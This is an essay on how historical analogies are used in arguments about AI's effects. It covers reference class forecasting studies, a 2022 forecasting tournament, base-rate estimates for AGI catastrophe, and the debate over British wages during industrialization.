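# Historical analogies in arguments about AI, and the institutions they leave out

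## How an argument from a historical precedent works

A historical analogy compares a past episode with a present one, usually to predict how the present one will turn out or to decide what to do about it. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often use such analogies. Optimists cite industrialization and the internet. Those who fear a catastrophe cite the nuclear arms race, or conquests in which a stronger society displaced a weaker one. Sceptics who expect slow change cite the decades that electricity took to spread through factories. Laws, agencies, courts, unions, public money or alliances helped shape most of these episodes, but people often leave them out when they apply the episodes to AI.

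On 13 November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published a commentary by Rikki Schlott, *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*. Schlott grants that AI threatens to upend how people live, work and even think, and then offers history as a guide. The rest of the headline gives the lesson: "History Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". As numbered premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

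1. Earlier technologies also upended the way people lived and worked.
2. Those technologies made lives better, not worse.
3. AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter.
4. So AI will make lives better, not worse.

Only line 2 comes directly from the headline. The reader has to supply lines 1 and 3 for history to serve as a guide, and line 4 is the reassurance being offered.

Jessica Melugin and Jeremy Nighohossian of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, make the same argument in *How AI is already improving lives*, a 2026 column in the Miami Herald. They write that electricity replaced whale oil, cars supplanted horses, calculators replaced slide rules and spreadsheets replaced calculators. (Kerosene had largely replaced whale oil before electric light arrived, but this doesn't affect their argument.) They describe each change as both disruptive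 and progress, conclude "So, too, will it be with AI," and advise lawmakers not to block AI's growth out of fear. No law, agency or public funder appears in the historical passage. Their institute has also released a video, *Who Will Write the Future?*, which likens AI to the Industrial Revolution as something that raises the standard of living for all Americans. Anyone making that comparison has to account for the decades when British wages lagged behind industrial output.

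Philosophers have a general form for such reasoning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, it has three lines: one thing resembles another in certain known respects; the first has some further feature; therefore the second has that feature too, or something like it. The conclusion never follows with certainty, and the support for it ranges from strong to almost nil. For a technology, with its institutions written back in, the form becomes:

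1. Technology T, together with institutions I, led to outcome O.
2. AI resembles T.
3. So AI will lead to O.

T might be the car, I might be the driving tests, traffic law and public roads that developed around it, and O might be cheap travel with a number of road deaths that most people accept.

### Terms

The car will also do to fix the vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | A past episode that someone cites as evidence about what AI will do or how to govern it | "Cars made people better off, so AI will too" |
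| Source case | The past episode on which an analogy draws | The spread of the car |
| Target case | The present episode to which someone applies the analogy | The spread of AI |
| Enabling institution | A law, organization, funding arrangement or settled practice without which the precedent's outcome would have been less likely, slower or different | Driving tests and traffic law |
| Counterpart | Something in the target case that does the job the enabling institution did in the source case | A test that an AI agent must pass before it may handle customers' money |
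| Transfer | A precedent transfers when its outcome is good evidence for the same outcome in the target case | The car's record transfers if whatever kept its harms tolerable is at work for AI too |
| Surface similarity | Likeness in visible features, such as power or novelty, as opposed to likeness in the causes of the outcome | Cars and AI both alarmed people when they were new |
| Reference class | A set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their outcomes to guide a forecast | Machines that took over most of the work in an existing trade |
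| Base rate | The share of cases in a reference class that had a given outcome | 60 per cent, if wages rose within ten years in six out of ten such trades |
| Outside view | Forecasting from the record of similar cases instead of from the details of the case at hand | Starting from that 60 per cent before looking at what AI models can do |

Surface similarity is easy to mistake for analogy. The psychologist Dedre Gentner, in *Analogy* (2025), defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. Gentner and Smith's *Analogical Reasoning* (2012) gives the example of an electric circuit and a plumbing system. A wire looks nothing like a pipe, but the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant, and the pressure difference along a pipe equals the rate of flow times a constant, so reasoning about pressure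 carries over to voltage. Two technologies can both be powerful, new and frightening without sharing any relation that affects who ends up better off.

### The premise that drops out

Suppose that the outcome O needed the institutions I. Then AI will lead to O only if AI has those institutions as well, or counterparts to them, and has them either now or soon enough. Anyone who moves from lines 1 and 2 of the general form to line 3 has therefore accepted one of three further premises:

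- O did not need I, because the technology would have been enough.
- AI already has I, or a counterpart.
- Someone will build I, or a counterpart, in time.

Writing "T led to O" without mentioning I hides this choice but does not remove it. If a precedent had several enabling institutions, the argument needs one of the three premises for each institution, and doubt about any of these premises makes O less likely.

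The environmental activist Zion Lights defends the claim that technology is enough. In *Technology is the only thing that has ever reduced poverty*, Lights attributes every major improvement in human wellbeing, from longer lives to rarer famines, to technological advance rather than moral evolution or political reform, and argues that innovation has saved more lives than any social programme. If Lights is right about where the improvements began, technology was necessary for them, but the argument about AI works only if technology was also sufficient. Ranking technology and social programmes by lives saved doesn't help if each needed the other, just as nobody can work out how much of a fire came from the match and how much from the oxygen.

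*Causal inference and random trials* (2013), a post on the blog Understanding Society, summarizes the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes of this sort, which Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie apply to public policy. Mackie defines a cause as a necessary part of a package of conditions. The part cannot produce the effect alone, but the whole package can, and so might a different package. A match starts a fire only if there is oxygen and something dry to burn, and lightning might have started the fire without a match. If technologies work like this, "technology made lives better" describes only one part of the package that made them better. AI would also not necessarily need the same institutions as the car or the loom, since a different package might work as well.

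Cartwright and Hardie warn against inferring "it will work here" from "it worked there". A policy's success in one place shows that it played a part in some causal principle that holds in that place. Predicting success elsewhere takes separate evidence that such a principle holds in the new place too. Menno Rol and Cartwright, in *Warranting the use of causal claims*, call the other things a policy needs in order to work "helping factors" and expect their distribution to be "unique or local". Helping factors include the institutions people built that enabled the policy to work.

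An optimist can reasonably reply that nobody needs to understand the causes if the record is good enough. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. He had noticed that lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory in twelve ways, including its colour, crooked path and smell, but he knew of no causal link between these properties and the attraction to points. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites this case against the philosopher Mary Hesse, who required every good analogy to rest on a known causal relation. Melugin and Nighohossian's list of horses, slide rules and calculators might work in the same way, since each example ends in progress.

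The reply has two weaknesses. First, a list of successes can separate the effect of the technology from that of its institutions only if some of the cases lacked those institutions. If courts, schools and property law were present in every case, the list is equally good evidence for them. Second, the list has to include failures. A reader commenting on *The technology bucket error*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, agrees that neither "tech=good" nor "tech=bad" can serve as a premise about AI, since many technologies have been bad, though the same reader thinks a large share of people, perhaps most, are too pessimistic about new technology. Franklin wrote "Let the experiment be made" at the end of his own argument from analogy.

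Contract law, courts, antitrust statutes and unions all exist, which supports the view that AI already has the institutions it needs, but an institution can exist without doing its job. Unions are already making demands about AI. Members of the New York Times Guild, the union pictured above Melugin and Nighohossian's column in the Miami Herald, rallied on 20 May 2026 for stronger AI protections, among other demands. *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, lists reforms that AI still calls for: companies should pay the energy and environmental costs of development, governments should tax profits adequately and redistribute them, and corporations should owe duties to more than their majority shareholders. The post also calls for strong enforcement of antitrust law, although the United States has had such law since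 1890. Whether that law counts as a counterpart for AI depends on what regulators and judges do with it.

Some writers state explicitly that a good outcome depends on institutions arriving in time. Kevin Frazier, in *The AI Future*, a commentary that Cato carried in February 2026, expects an age of neither doom nor delirium if people commit to "disciplined, rights-respecting, iterative governance". This is more careful than citing the precedent alone, because readers can see what the good outcome depends on and ask how likely it is. Turning the condition into a forecast also requires claiming that governments will make the commitment and that the rules will work before the harms become hard to undo. Frazier's own description of the pace gives some reason to worry about the timing, since he supposes technologists would probably say that AI has progressed beyond their wildest expectations in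 little more than three years.

Many omissions are harmless. An account of why calculators replaced slide rules can leave out the law without losing much. A writer who argues from one American technology to another may leave out the courts because courts are present in both cases.

An institution may also have made things worse. *Time to open our eyes about AI* (2026), Alex Passey's column in the Winnipeg Free Press, retells the story of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. Owners used new machines to cut jobs and wages, people who lost their livelihoods had no safety net, and the government passed laws that restricted collective bargaining. Passey's account therefore includes both a missing institution and a harmful one. If it is retold as a story about machines alone, listeners will blame the machines for what the bargaining laws did and expect too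 much misery from AI in a country where workers are free to organize. Other institutions only slow down a good outcome, and leaving those out makes the technology look weaker than it was.

Pessimists also leave out the institutions that helped. Someone who cites the nuclear arms race as a forecast for AI without mentioning the treaties and inspections that later restrained it makes the same kind of omission as someone who cites the car and leaves out the driving test.

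### Four uses of a precedent

Schlott uses history to predict an outcome. Sophia Hatz's review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes three other uses of a precedent: supplying a template for policy, warning of what fails, and widening the range of options people consider. Hatz concludes that, of these, only the direct transfer of a policy requires close similarity between the two cases. Prediction requires it too, since a forecast that AI will lead to O is only as good as the match between the causes of O then and now.

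For prediction, Hesse's standards are about right, even if Franklin once succeeded without knowing the cause. The features the two cases share should be causally related to the outcome, and there should be no known difference in anything essential to it. A column in The Washington Times (2026) doesn't meet these standards. Its author concedes that AI will bring disparities in wealth and opportunity, as progress has done before, and sees no reason to expect this case to be different. But failing to notice a difference is weak evidence of a likeness, and one of the textbook guidelines in the Stanford entry is that an analogy is weaker the less we know about either case.

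A precedent used as a template for an institution needs the closest match to the present case, but only in the features that the institution deals with. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency account for nuclear material, so the proposed AI agency modelled on it would need something in AI that inspectors can find and count. Both technologies are dangerous, which may be a reason to want inspectors, but that similarity doesn't show that AI has anything they could inspect.

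A warning needs less support than a prediction. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how oil and tobacco companies misrepresented critical data while governments were deciding what to do, but says the comparison does not imply that AI will follow the same trajectory or that AI companies have the same motives. It draws a lesson about the need for transparency and accountability, and a couple of cases are enough to show that firms can mislead the public about harm. Joel Thayer uses social media in much the same way in *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous*. Thayer warns against accepting whatever market structure emerges by default, as happened with social media, and calls doing nothing "a very risky gamble", which is a claim about risk. A claim that AI will do to society what social media did would be a prediction, and like Schlott's, it would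 need an account of causes. Differences between the cases can also serve as warnings, and Hatz counts it as a lesson in its own right when a policy that worked for nuclear technology turns out to be unsuited to AI.

A precedent needs hardly any similarity to the present case to widen the options. In Liu, Palmer and Erkers's *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (2026), an interview in the magazine Asterisk, the historian Ada Palmer calls history "a wide palette of alternatives" that people reach for in times of crisis, as the French did around their revolution when they put on what they imagined to be Roman dress. A precedent used this way gives an option what the Stanford entry calls "prima facie plausibility", which means there are enough grounds to investigate the option but doesn't assign it a probability. If people once built an institution, it was possible under the conditions of the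 time, but it may not work for AI. Anyone who wants to rely on the precedent to show that it would work has to meet the stricter standard for a template.

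## What forecasting research shows about predicting from past cases

Researchers have tested how well people predict from past cases, mostly on questions with many precedents, such as the cost of a railway or a film's box-office revenue. Past cases usually improved the predictions. There is much less evidence about events with few precedents, such as the arrival of advanced AI. Franklin was right about lightning rods without knowing the cause, but this research gives optimists about AI only limited support for relying on the record of earlier technologies in the same way.

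### Reference class forecasting

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), by the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg, describes a team that was designing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was a member. Each person on the team estimated how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. When asked how long similar teams had needed from the same stage, the team's curriculum expert said that about 40 per cent had given up, and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

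The expert had known about the other teams all along, but his first estimate was as optimistic as everyone else's. It was an inside view, built from the team's goals, its resources and the obstacles it could foresee. His second estimate was an outside view. Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure:

1. Choose a class of past cases, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new case.
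2. Find out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Place the new case in the distribution. Without good evidence that it is better or worse than the others, treat it as typical.

For the curriculum project, the reference class was the teams that the expert could remember. About 40 per cent of such teams could be expected never to finish, and the rest to take seven to ten years. The forecast for a slightly below-average team therefore belonged somewhat towards the worse end of that distribution.

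Flyvbjerg applied the procedure to public works. After inflation, railways had cost on average 44.7 per cent more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8 per cent more, and roads 20.4 per cent more. The forecasts had not improved in 70 years. For the British Department for Transport, he assembled a class of 172 completed road projects. The overrun was at most 10 per cent in 40 per cent of them, and at most 32 per cent in 80 per cent of them. If a new road is typical of this class and planners estimate its cost at £100 million, they therefore need a budget of £132 million for an 80 per cent chance of staying within it.

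In October 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup used the same method to check the budget for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters expected it to cost about £320 million, including £64 million for surprises. Arup started with their base cost of £255 million and added 57 per cent, the increase needed for an 80 per cent chance of staying within budget on rail projects. This gave £400 million, which Arup warned was probably still too low for a project at such an early stage. The trams started running in 2014, three years late, at a cost of about £628 million in 2004 prices. That was about £228 million more than Arup's outside-view estimate and £308 million more than the promoters' estimate.

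Flyvbjerg blames such errors on optimism and, where cities compete for the same funds, on planners who deliberately understate costs. Neither cause depends much on the particular railway, so past overruns are a good guide to future ones. He concedes that the method may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a suitable class of past cases is harder to find for a new technology.

Even a good record of past cases has gaps. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, collected data on 2,062 public investments from 104 countries and found average cost overruns ranging from 24 per cent for roads to 85 per cent for dams. They think the true figures are worse, because data on badly run projects often go unpublished. Their data also leave out projects that were proposed but never built. A list of famous technologies has larger gaps, because the technologies that came to nothing are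 the hardest to remember.

### Structured analogies

People who argue from history tend to have only one or two cases. In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong suspected that people look for an analogy that supports what they already expect and then stop. They mention the US Environmental Protection Agency, which approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after treating the British port of Milford Haven as the most comparable site and looking for no other comparisons. Milford Haven had not been running long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near it and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

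Green and Armstrong's procedure makes people look for more analogies and takes the final step out of their hands:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target case, with advice from unbiased experts or from experts with opposing biases, and lists the possible outcomes where feasible.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar situations, preferably at least five.
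3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each analogy's similarity to the target from 0 to 10, and picks the possible outcome that best matches how the analogy turned out.
5. The administrator derives a forecast by a rule. In the study, the forecast was the outcome of the analogy with the highest rating.

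One expert, asked about a hostile bid for a telephone company, thought of a bank takeover (rated 8 for similarity), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of facilities (3). The bank takeover best matched the option in which the bid succeeded at about the price first offered, so that option is the forecast under the rule.

The study used eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, with between three and six possible outcomes each. Experts made 106 forecasts with unaided judgement and supplied analogies for 97 more. The percentages of correct forecasts were:

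| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telephone company | 25 | 0 | 8 |
| Artists occupying a gallery to demand state support | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Professional athletes demanding 55 per cent of revenue | 25 | 18 | 57 |
| Employee contesting the downgrading of her job | 25 | 31 | 36 |
| Manufacturer deciding whether to build new plants | 33 | 36 | 38 |
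| Supermarket chain considering a novel sales arrangement | 33 | 38 | 50 |
| Neighbouring countries in dispute over a dam | 33 | 50 | 92 |
| Nurses threatening to strike over pay | 33 | 73 | 57 |
| Average | 28 | 32 | 46 |

Unaided experts barely beat chance. Analogies helped most when the experts knew a lot about them. When an expert could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest, 60 per cent of forecasts were correct, although there were only 23 such forecasts. Long experience of managing conflicts did not help. Letting the experts make their own predictions after the exercise did not help either, as these were right 42 per cent of the time. In the 22 cases where experts contradicted their own analogies, they were right only 25 per cent of the time, while applying the rule for forecasting from those analogies would have been right 45 per cent of the time.

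Forecasts were 56 per cent accurate when the expert had thought of two or more analogies and 38 per cent accurate when the expert had thought of only one. But when Green and Armstrong pooled all 210 usable analogies, in four different ways, accuracy fell to about 40 per cent, so the benefit did not come from averaging. Experts with several analogies may have had a better chance of finding a close one, or they may have known more.

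That second possibility is a problem for the whole comparison, because Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. Describing analogies took more work and drew fewer replies, so the people who did it may have been keener. Of the 106 unaided forecasts, 44 came from people who couldn't think of any analogies when asked. Those 44 were slightly more accurate than the other unaided forecasts, so they didn't lower the average, but the structured group still consisted only of people who knew of a comparable case. The study also covered only eight conflicts, and in the nurses' dispute unaided judgement was clearly more accurate. The reported significance level of 0.04 comes from a one-tailed test, and a two-tailed test would roughly double it.

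Green also found that role-playing produced more accurate forecasts than analogies did. He had students play the parties in eight conflicts and act out what happened next, and 62 per cent of the resulting forecasts were correct, against 45 per cent for structured analogies and about a third for game theorists. The students worked from a description of what each party wanted, without any past cases. This is closer to an inside view than an outside one, so this research does not show that predicting from past cases is always more accurate than thinking about the case at hand.

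### Private equity and films

In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) report two studies that bear on how many cases to use. In the first, on private-equity investment decisions, forming a reference class worked better than relying on a few analogies the decision maker happened to know. In the second, on film revenue, similarity-based forecasting, which keeps a whole class of cases but gives more weight to those most like the target, produced better forecasts than regression models.

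In the film study, which Dan Lovallo describes in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’*, raters saw only a poster and a one- or two-line description of each film and judged how similar it was to each of 40 others. Hollywood may have room to improve its forecasting. The head of a major studio, interviewed for McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, said he typically used one comparable film to forecast revenue and had never used more than two.

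*Bias Busters* also describes an exercise in which a group of private-equity investors forecast the return on a current investment by working through the steps it would have to take. Their median forecast was about 50 per cent. They then compared the investment with categories of similar investments and saw that they were expecting more than double what the most similar ones had returned.

The exercise measured the gap between two forecasts. It could not measure their accuracy, because nobody yet knew how the investment would turn out. But it would be strange if investments always beat their own category, so the investors needed a reason to think theirs would.

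Pooling cases improved forecasts for films but worsened them for conflicts. One likely reason is that the conflict experts supplied whatever cases they could remember, including analogies they rated as weak, whereas the films in a class of 40 were at least all from the same business and had revenue figures. Someone who lists technologies from memory to predict the effects of AI is in the same position as the conflict experts.

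### AI forecasts made in 2022

Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute published the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

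AI progressed much faster than either superforecasters or domain experts expected. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent. The forecasting tournament also asked about three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Across the benchmarks and the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

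Forecasts about climate technology erred in the opposite direction and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million and 0.60 million. Railway forecasts nearly always err in the same direction, so a forecaster can correct for the bias. A single class of "emerging technologies" that included both AI and carbon capture would have no such consistent bias, and a correction based on either one would have made forecasts of the other worse.

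Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. This counts in favour of simple outside views, but predicting no change would have missed the Olympiad result. Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with how likely people thought an existential catastrophe was, so the scores don't help answer the larger questions.

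### Reference classes for an AI catastrophe

Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried to find base rates for the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans. He reasons that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust, so even a rough one is useful. Depending on how he chose and combined the classes, the probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 came out anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. These are priors, meaning starting points that further arguments should move. His main estimates for a fifty-year period are:

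| Reference class | What he measures | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that they drive extinct | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
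| AI systems so far | Chance of an incident that kills eight billion people | 0 to 0.104% | 0.072% | 0.139% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.065% |

Using species instead of asteroids as the comparison raises the arithmetic mean more than a thousandfold. Species may be the better comparison because AGI, like animals and unlike asteroids, might pursue goals, but the causes of extinction in nature may have little to do with AGI.

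Forecasters also have to make choices within each class. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out shortly after humans arrived. Freitas-Groff includes that figure, but he also divides it by eight to get 6.25 per cent, because there are eight species of great ape and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Dividing by the 450 species of primate instead gives 0.11 per cent. All three calculations use the same fossil record and differ only in which animals count as the precedent.

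No invention has yet caused human extinction, so a simple base rate would be zero. Freitas-Groff instead assumes a Beta distribution with both parameters set to 0.5 and updates it with the historical record. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, the estimated probability that the next one causes extinction is 0.5/(n + 1). Seven such inventions would give 6.25 per cent and 81 would give 0.61 per cent, roughly the range of his own estimates. The result therefore depends on the starting distribution and on how many inventions seemed threatening at the time, a count he admits is subjective.

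The result also depends on the choice of average. With Freitas-Groff's weights, the arithmetic mean across all the classes is 3.75 per cent and the geometric mean is 0.03 per cent, so people who agreed about every class and every weight could still differ by a factor of more than 100. The two means differ so much because small probabilities barely affect the arithmetic mean. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10 per cent and 0.001 per cent is about 5 per cent. Their geometric mean is about 0.1 per cent, because it gives a hundredfold difference the same weight upwards or downwards.

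Freitas-Groff concludes that there is a case for concern that doesn't rest on speculation, and that most of the classes don't support a better-than-even chance of doom. Both conclusions seem to be fair descriptions of his classes, but they apply to AI only if AI belongs in at least one of those classes.

### Reference class tennis

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes Hans Reichenbach's 1949 statement that one event may belong to many classes, "from which different probabilities will result". The paper separates the metaphysical question of whether an event has one true probability from the practical question of which class to use. It argues that there is no real problem, because people construct probabilities with models instead of discovering them. Even if that is right, a forecaster still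 has to pick a class.

People arguing about AI choose very different reference classes, the sets of past cases from which they predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, calls this "reference class tennis". A contributor to the forum LessWrong had classed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which supposedly have a success rate of zero. The economist Robin Hanson classed it with jumps in the rate of growth. By his figures, the human population doubled every 230,000 years in the age of hunters and every 860 years in the age of farmers, and the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Extrapolating from these, he expected the next kind of growth to have a doubling time of one or two weeks. Yudkowsky answered that he could just as well choose the origin of life and the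 start of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look far too conservative.

Yudkowsky accepts the outside view for cases such as homework. A student who has repeatedly planned to finish ten days early and finished one day early can expect the same result on the next assignment, because it is much like the earlier ones. He denies that the origin of farming and the arrival of self-improving AI are similar enough to justify this kind of prediction, and prefers to reason about causes, even if that yields only weak and vague predictions.

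Hanson replied in the comments that he had never meant to end the discussion, and that he had given many other arguments. He thought the issue was how well grounded each side's abstractions were. Yudkowsky relied on "intelligence" and "self-improving", and Hanson wanted to see the track record of people who had used those concepts to make predictions. In a later reply, which *Model Combination and Adjustment* quotes, he said he was only warning against too much reliance on "unvetted" abstractions, not claiming that there is one true analogy.

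In *Taboo “Outside View”*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to the term "outside view". He lists eight things that people call by that name, including extending a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds weird, and guesses that only about 20 per cent of uses involve a reference class. People can then use the evidence for reference-class forecasting to support methods that nobody has tested in the same way. He describes analogy as a reference class "with lower standards", because the sample can be small and the similarities weak. A critical reviewer of the essay thought that misuse was a poor reason to drop a helpful term and that asking people what they meant would be enough. Kokotajlo found that sensible but stood by his advice to drop the term.

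Freitas-Groff replies that reference classes should start a discussion rather than settle it. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of estimates helps to show what range is reasonable. Listing the classes also shows which one a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. This last point is the most persuasive. If one person's fear of AI depends on the comparison with species, and another's calm depends on the comparison with asteroids, they can at least argue about those comparisons. The spread is less informative, because it partly reflects which classes Freitas-Groff thought of and had data for.

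### Institutions inside a reference class

Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and Buhl (2012) found in *Geographical Variation in Project Cost Performance* that Dutch rail projects overran their budgets by an average of 11 per cent, compared with 27 per cent in other countries of north-west Europe and 44 per cent elsewhere. They advise anyone forecasting a railway's cost to use only projects from the same area as the reference class, and suggest that decision-making procedures or systems of government may help explain the gap.

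The evidence that institutions caused the gap is weak. Of the 26 Dutch projects, 23 were conventional railways, while the foreign ones included many metros and high-speed lines. Among conventional railways alone, the difference between the Netherlands and its neighbours could be due to chance. Roads overran by about a fifth everywhere. In their larger dataset, Flyvbjerg and Bester found only a few small differences between parts of the world, so planners may be about equally optimistic under any government.

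A forecaster can use the costs of past Dutch railways to predict the cost of a new one without knowing which institutions affected those costs. The new line will be subject to much the same ministries, courts, tendering rules and land law, so the past costs already reflect their effects. The forecaster would only need to know which of them mattered if parliament were about to change them.

The cases in a class of technological revolutions have much less in common. Textile machines, cars and nuclear weapons spread under different laws, some of which came only years after the technology. The share of such technologies that made people better off is an average over all these arrangements, and AI may arrive under ones that are better or worse than average. A forecaster could group the revolutions by their institutions, but there are so few that each group would contain only one or two cases,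 not enough for a base rate.

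## Industrialization and workers' living standards

Britain industrialized first, between roughly 1760 and 1850, and people who argue about AI draw opposite lessons from what happened to its workers. Those who believe, as Schlott does, that technology improves lives can point out that British workers were far richer in 1900 than in 1780. Pessimists reply that for much of that time the gains went to other people. Fortune (2026) drew a lesson for the AI boom from this history, saying that productivity soared while pay stagnated for more than 50 years. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the misery of English workers. According to The Economist, Silicon Valley's "thought leaders" often invoke it.

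### The wage figures

In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) compared output per worker with the real wage, meaning what a worker's pay could buy.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Over the whole 120 years, wages grew by about 150 per cent and output per worker by about 177 per cent. The worst years were 1800 to 1830, when output per worker grew by 0.63 per cent a year but real wages did not grow, so someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have reached 45 with average real wages no higher. Allen's figures can therefore support both an optimist who looks at 1900 and a pessimist who looks at 1840. Allen also estimates that labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late 18th century to about half by the middle of the 19th, while the share of profits doubled.

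The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, rejects this account in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*. It argues that wages did not take fifty years to rise, that war debts and bad harvests held incomes down, and that slow productivity growth left few gains to share. One study it cites found little change in labour's share of income. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2020) gives the figures behind that claim in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*.

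With better data, Crafts finds that output per worker grew by 38 per cent between 1780 and 1840, not 46. Estimates of real wage growth over the same years vary much more. Charles Feinstein's widely used series gives 12 per cent, and combining his money wages with Allen's price index gives 18. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf get 35 per cent, and Gregory Clark gets 46.5. Output per worker therefore grew about three times as fast as wages on the lowest estimate, but more slowly than wages on the highest.

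Allen attributes Clark's result mainly to a different consumer price index, and adds that wage growth pauses even when that index is used. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer the wage data of Clark or of Humphries and Weisdorf, so he keeps Allen's wages but changes what he compares them with.

His main point is that a worker and an employer can measure the same wage differently. Suppose a mill pays a worker the same money for ten years, while the price of cloth halves and the price of bread stays the same. The worker can buy no more bread than before, but the employer has to sell twice as much cloth to pay the wage. Crafts calls a wage measured against what workers buy "real consumption earnings", and a wage measured against what the economy produces a "real product wage". British exports such as cotton cloth were becoming much cheaper, so the two measures diverged. With 1770 set at 100,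 they were:

| Year | Output per worker | Real consumption earnings | Real product wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 |

Labour's share of national income changes with the ratio of the product wage to output per worker. Crafts starts from a share of 55.8 per cent in 1800. By 1840 the product wage had grown by 34 per cent and output per worker by 26 per cent, so the share was 55.8 × 1.34 ÷ 1.26, or about 59 per cent. In 2009 Allen had no suitable price index for the whole economy, so he used consumption earnings and got 49 per cent for 1840. In Crafts's figures, the share going to profits rose from 17 per cent in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but almost entirely at the expense of landowners.

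This is a strong reply to the claim that capitalists took the workers' share, but a weaker one to the claim that workers had to wait for the gains, because people live on consumption earnings, and those rose by only 27 per cent in the 70 years to 1840. Crafts replies that there were few gains to wait for, since output per worker grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year between 1770 and 1830, partly because steam power spread slowly. The population was also growing so fast that real wages would have fallen by about a quarter by 1820 if they had followed the pattern of earlier centuries.

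ITIF uses slow productivity growth against the pessimists, but slow growth also weakens the optimists' precedent. If AI raises output quickly, a period in which output barely rose is poor evidence about who will receive the gains. Crafts tells economists to look elsewhere for an example of rapid labour-saving progress hurting labour's share of income.

Sarah O'Connor, in *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?*, a Financial Times column of June 2026, finds the exchange "perplexing". She thinks the data are patchy, and that wage series omit much of what workers fought over, such as health, hours, child labour and independence. The estimates of national output that Allen used exist for only five years between 1760 and 1860, and he had to fill in the other years. Nobody kept national unemployment statistics either, as Schneider and Vipond (2023) note in *The Past and Future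 of Work*, so a steady wage index can hide the loss of thousands of jobs.

The largest known example is hand-spinning, which employed up to a tenth of the British population in 1770, mostly women and children. Machines eliminated the trade, few new jobs replaced it, and the losses lasted at least into the 1830s. O'Connor's column quotes Schneider's finding that many of the women could get only seasonal and insecure farm work, and some had no work at all. Later in the nineteenth century, mechanization destroyed about 150,000 jobs in British bootmaking and created 142,000, but the old bootmakers did not move into the new jobs.

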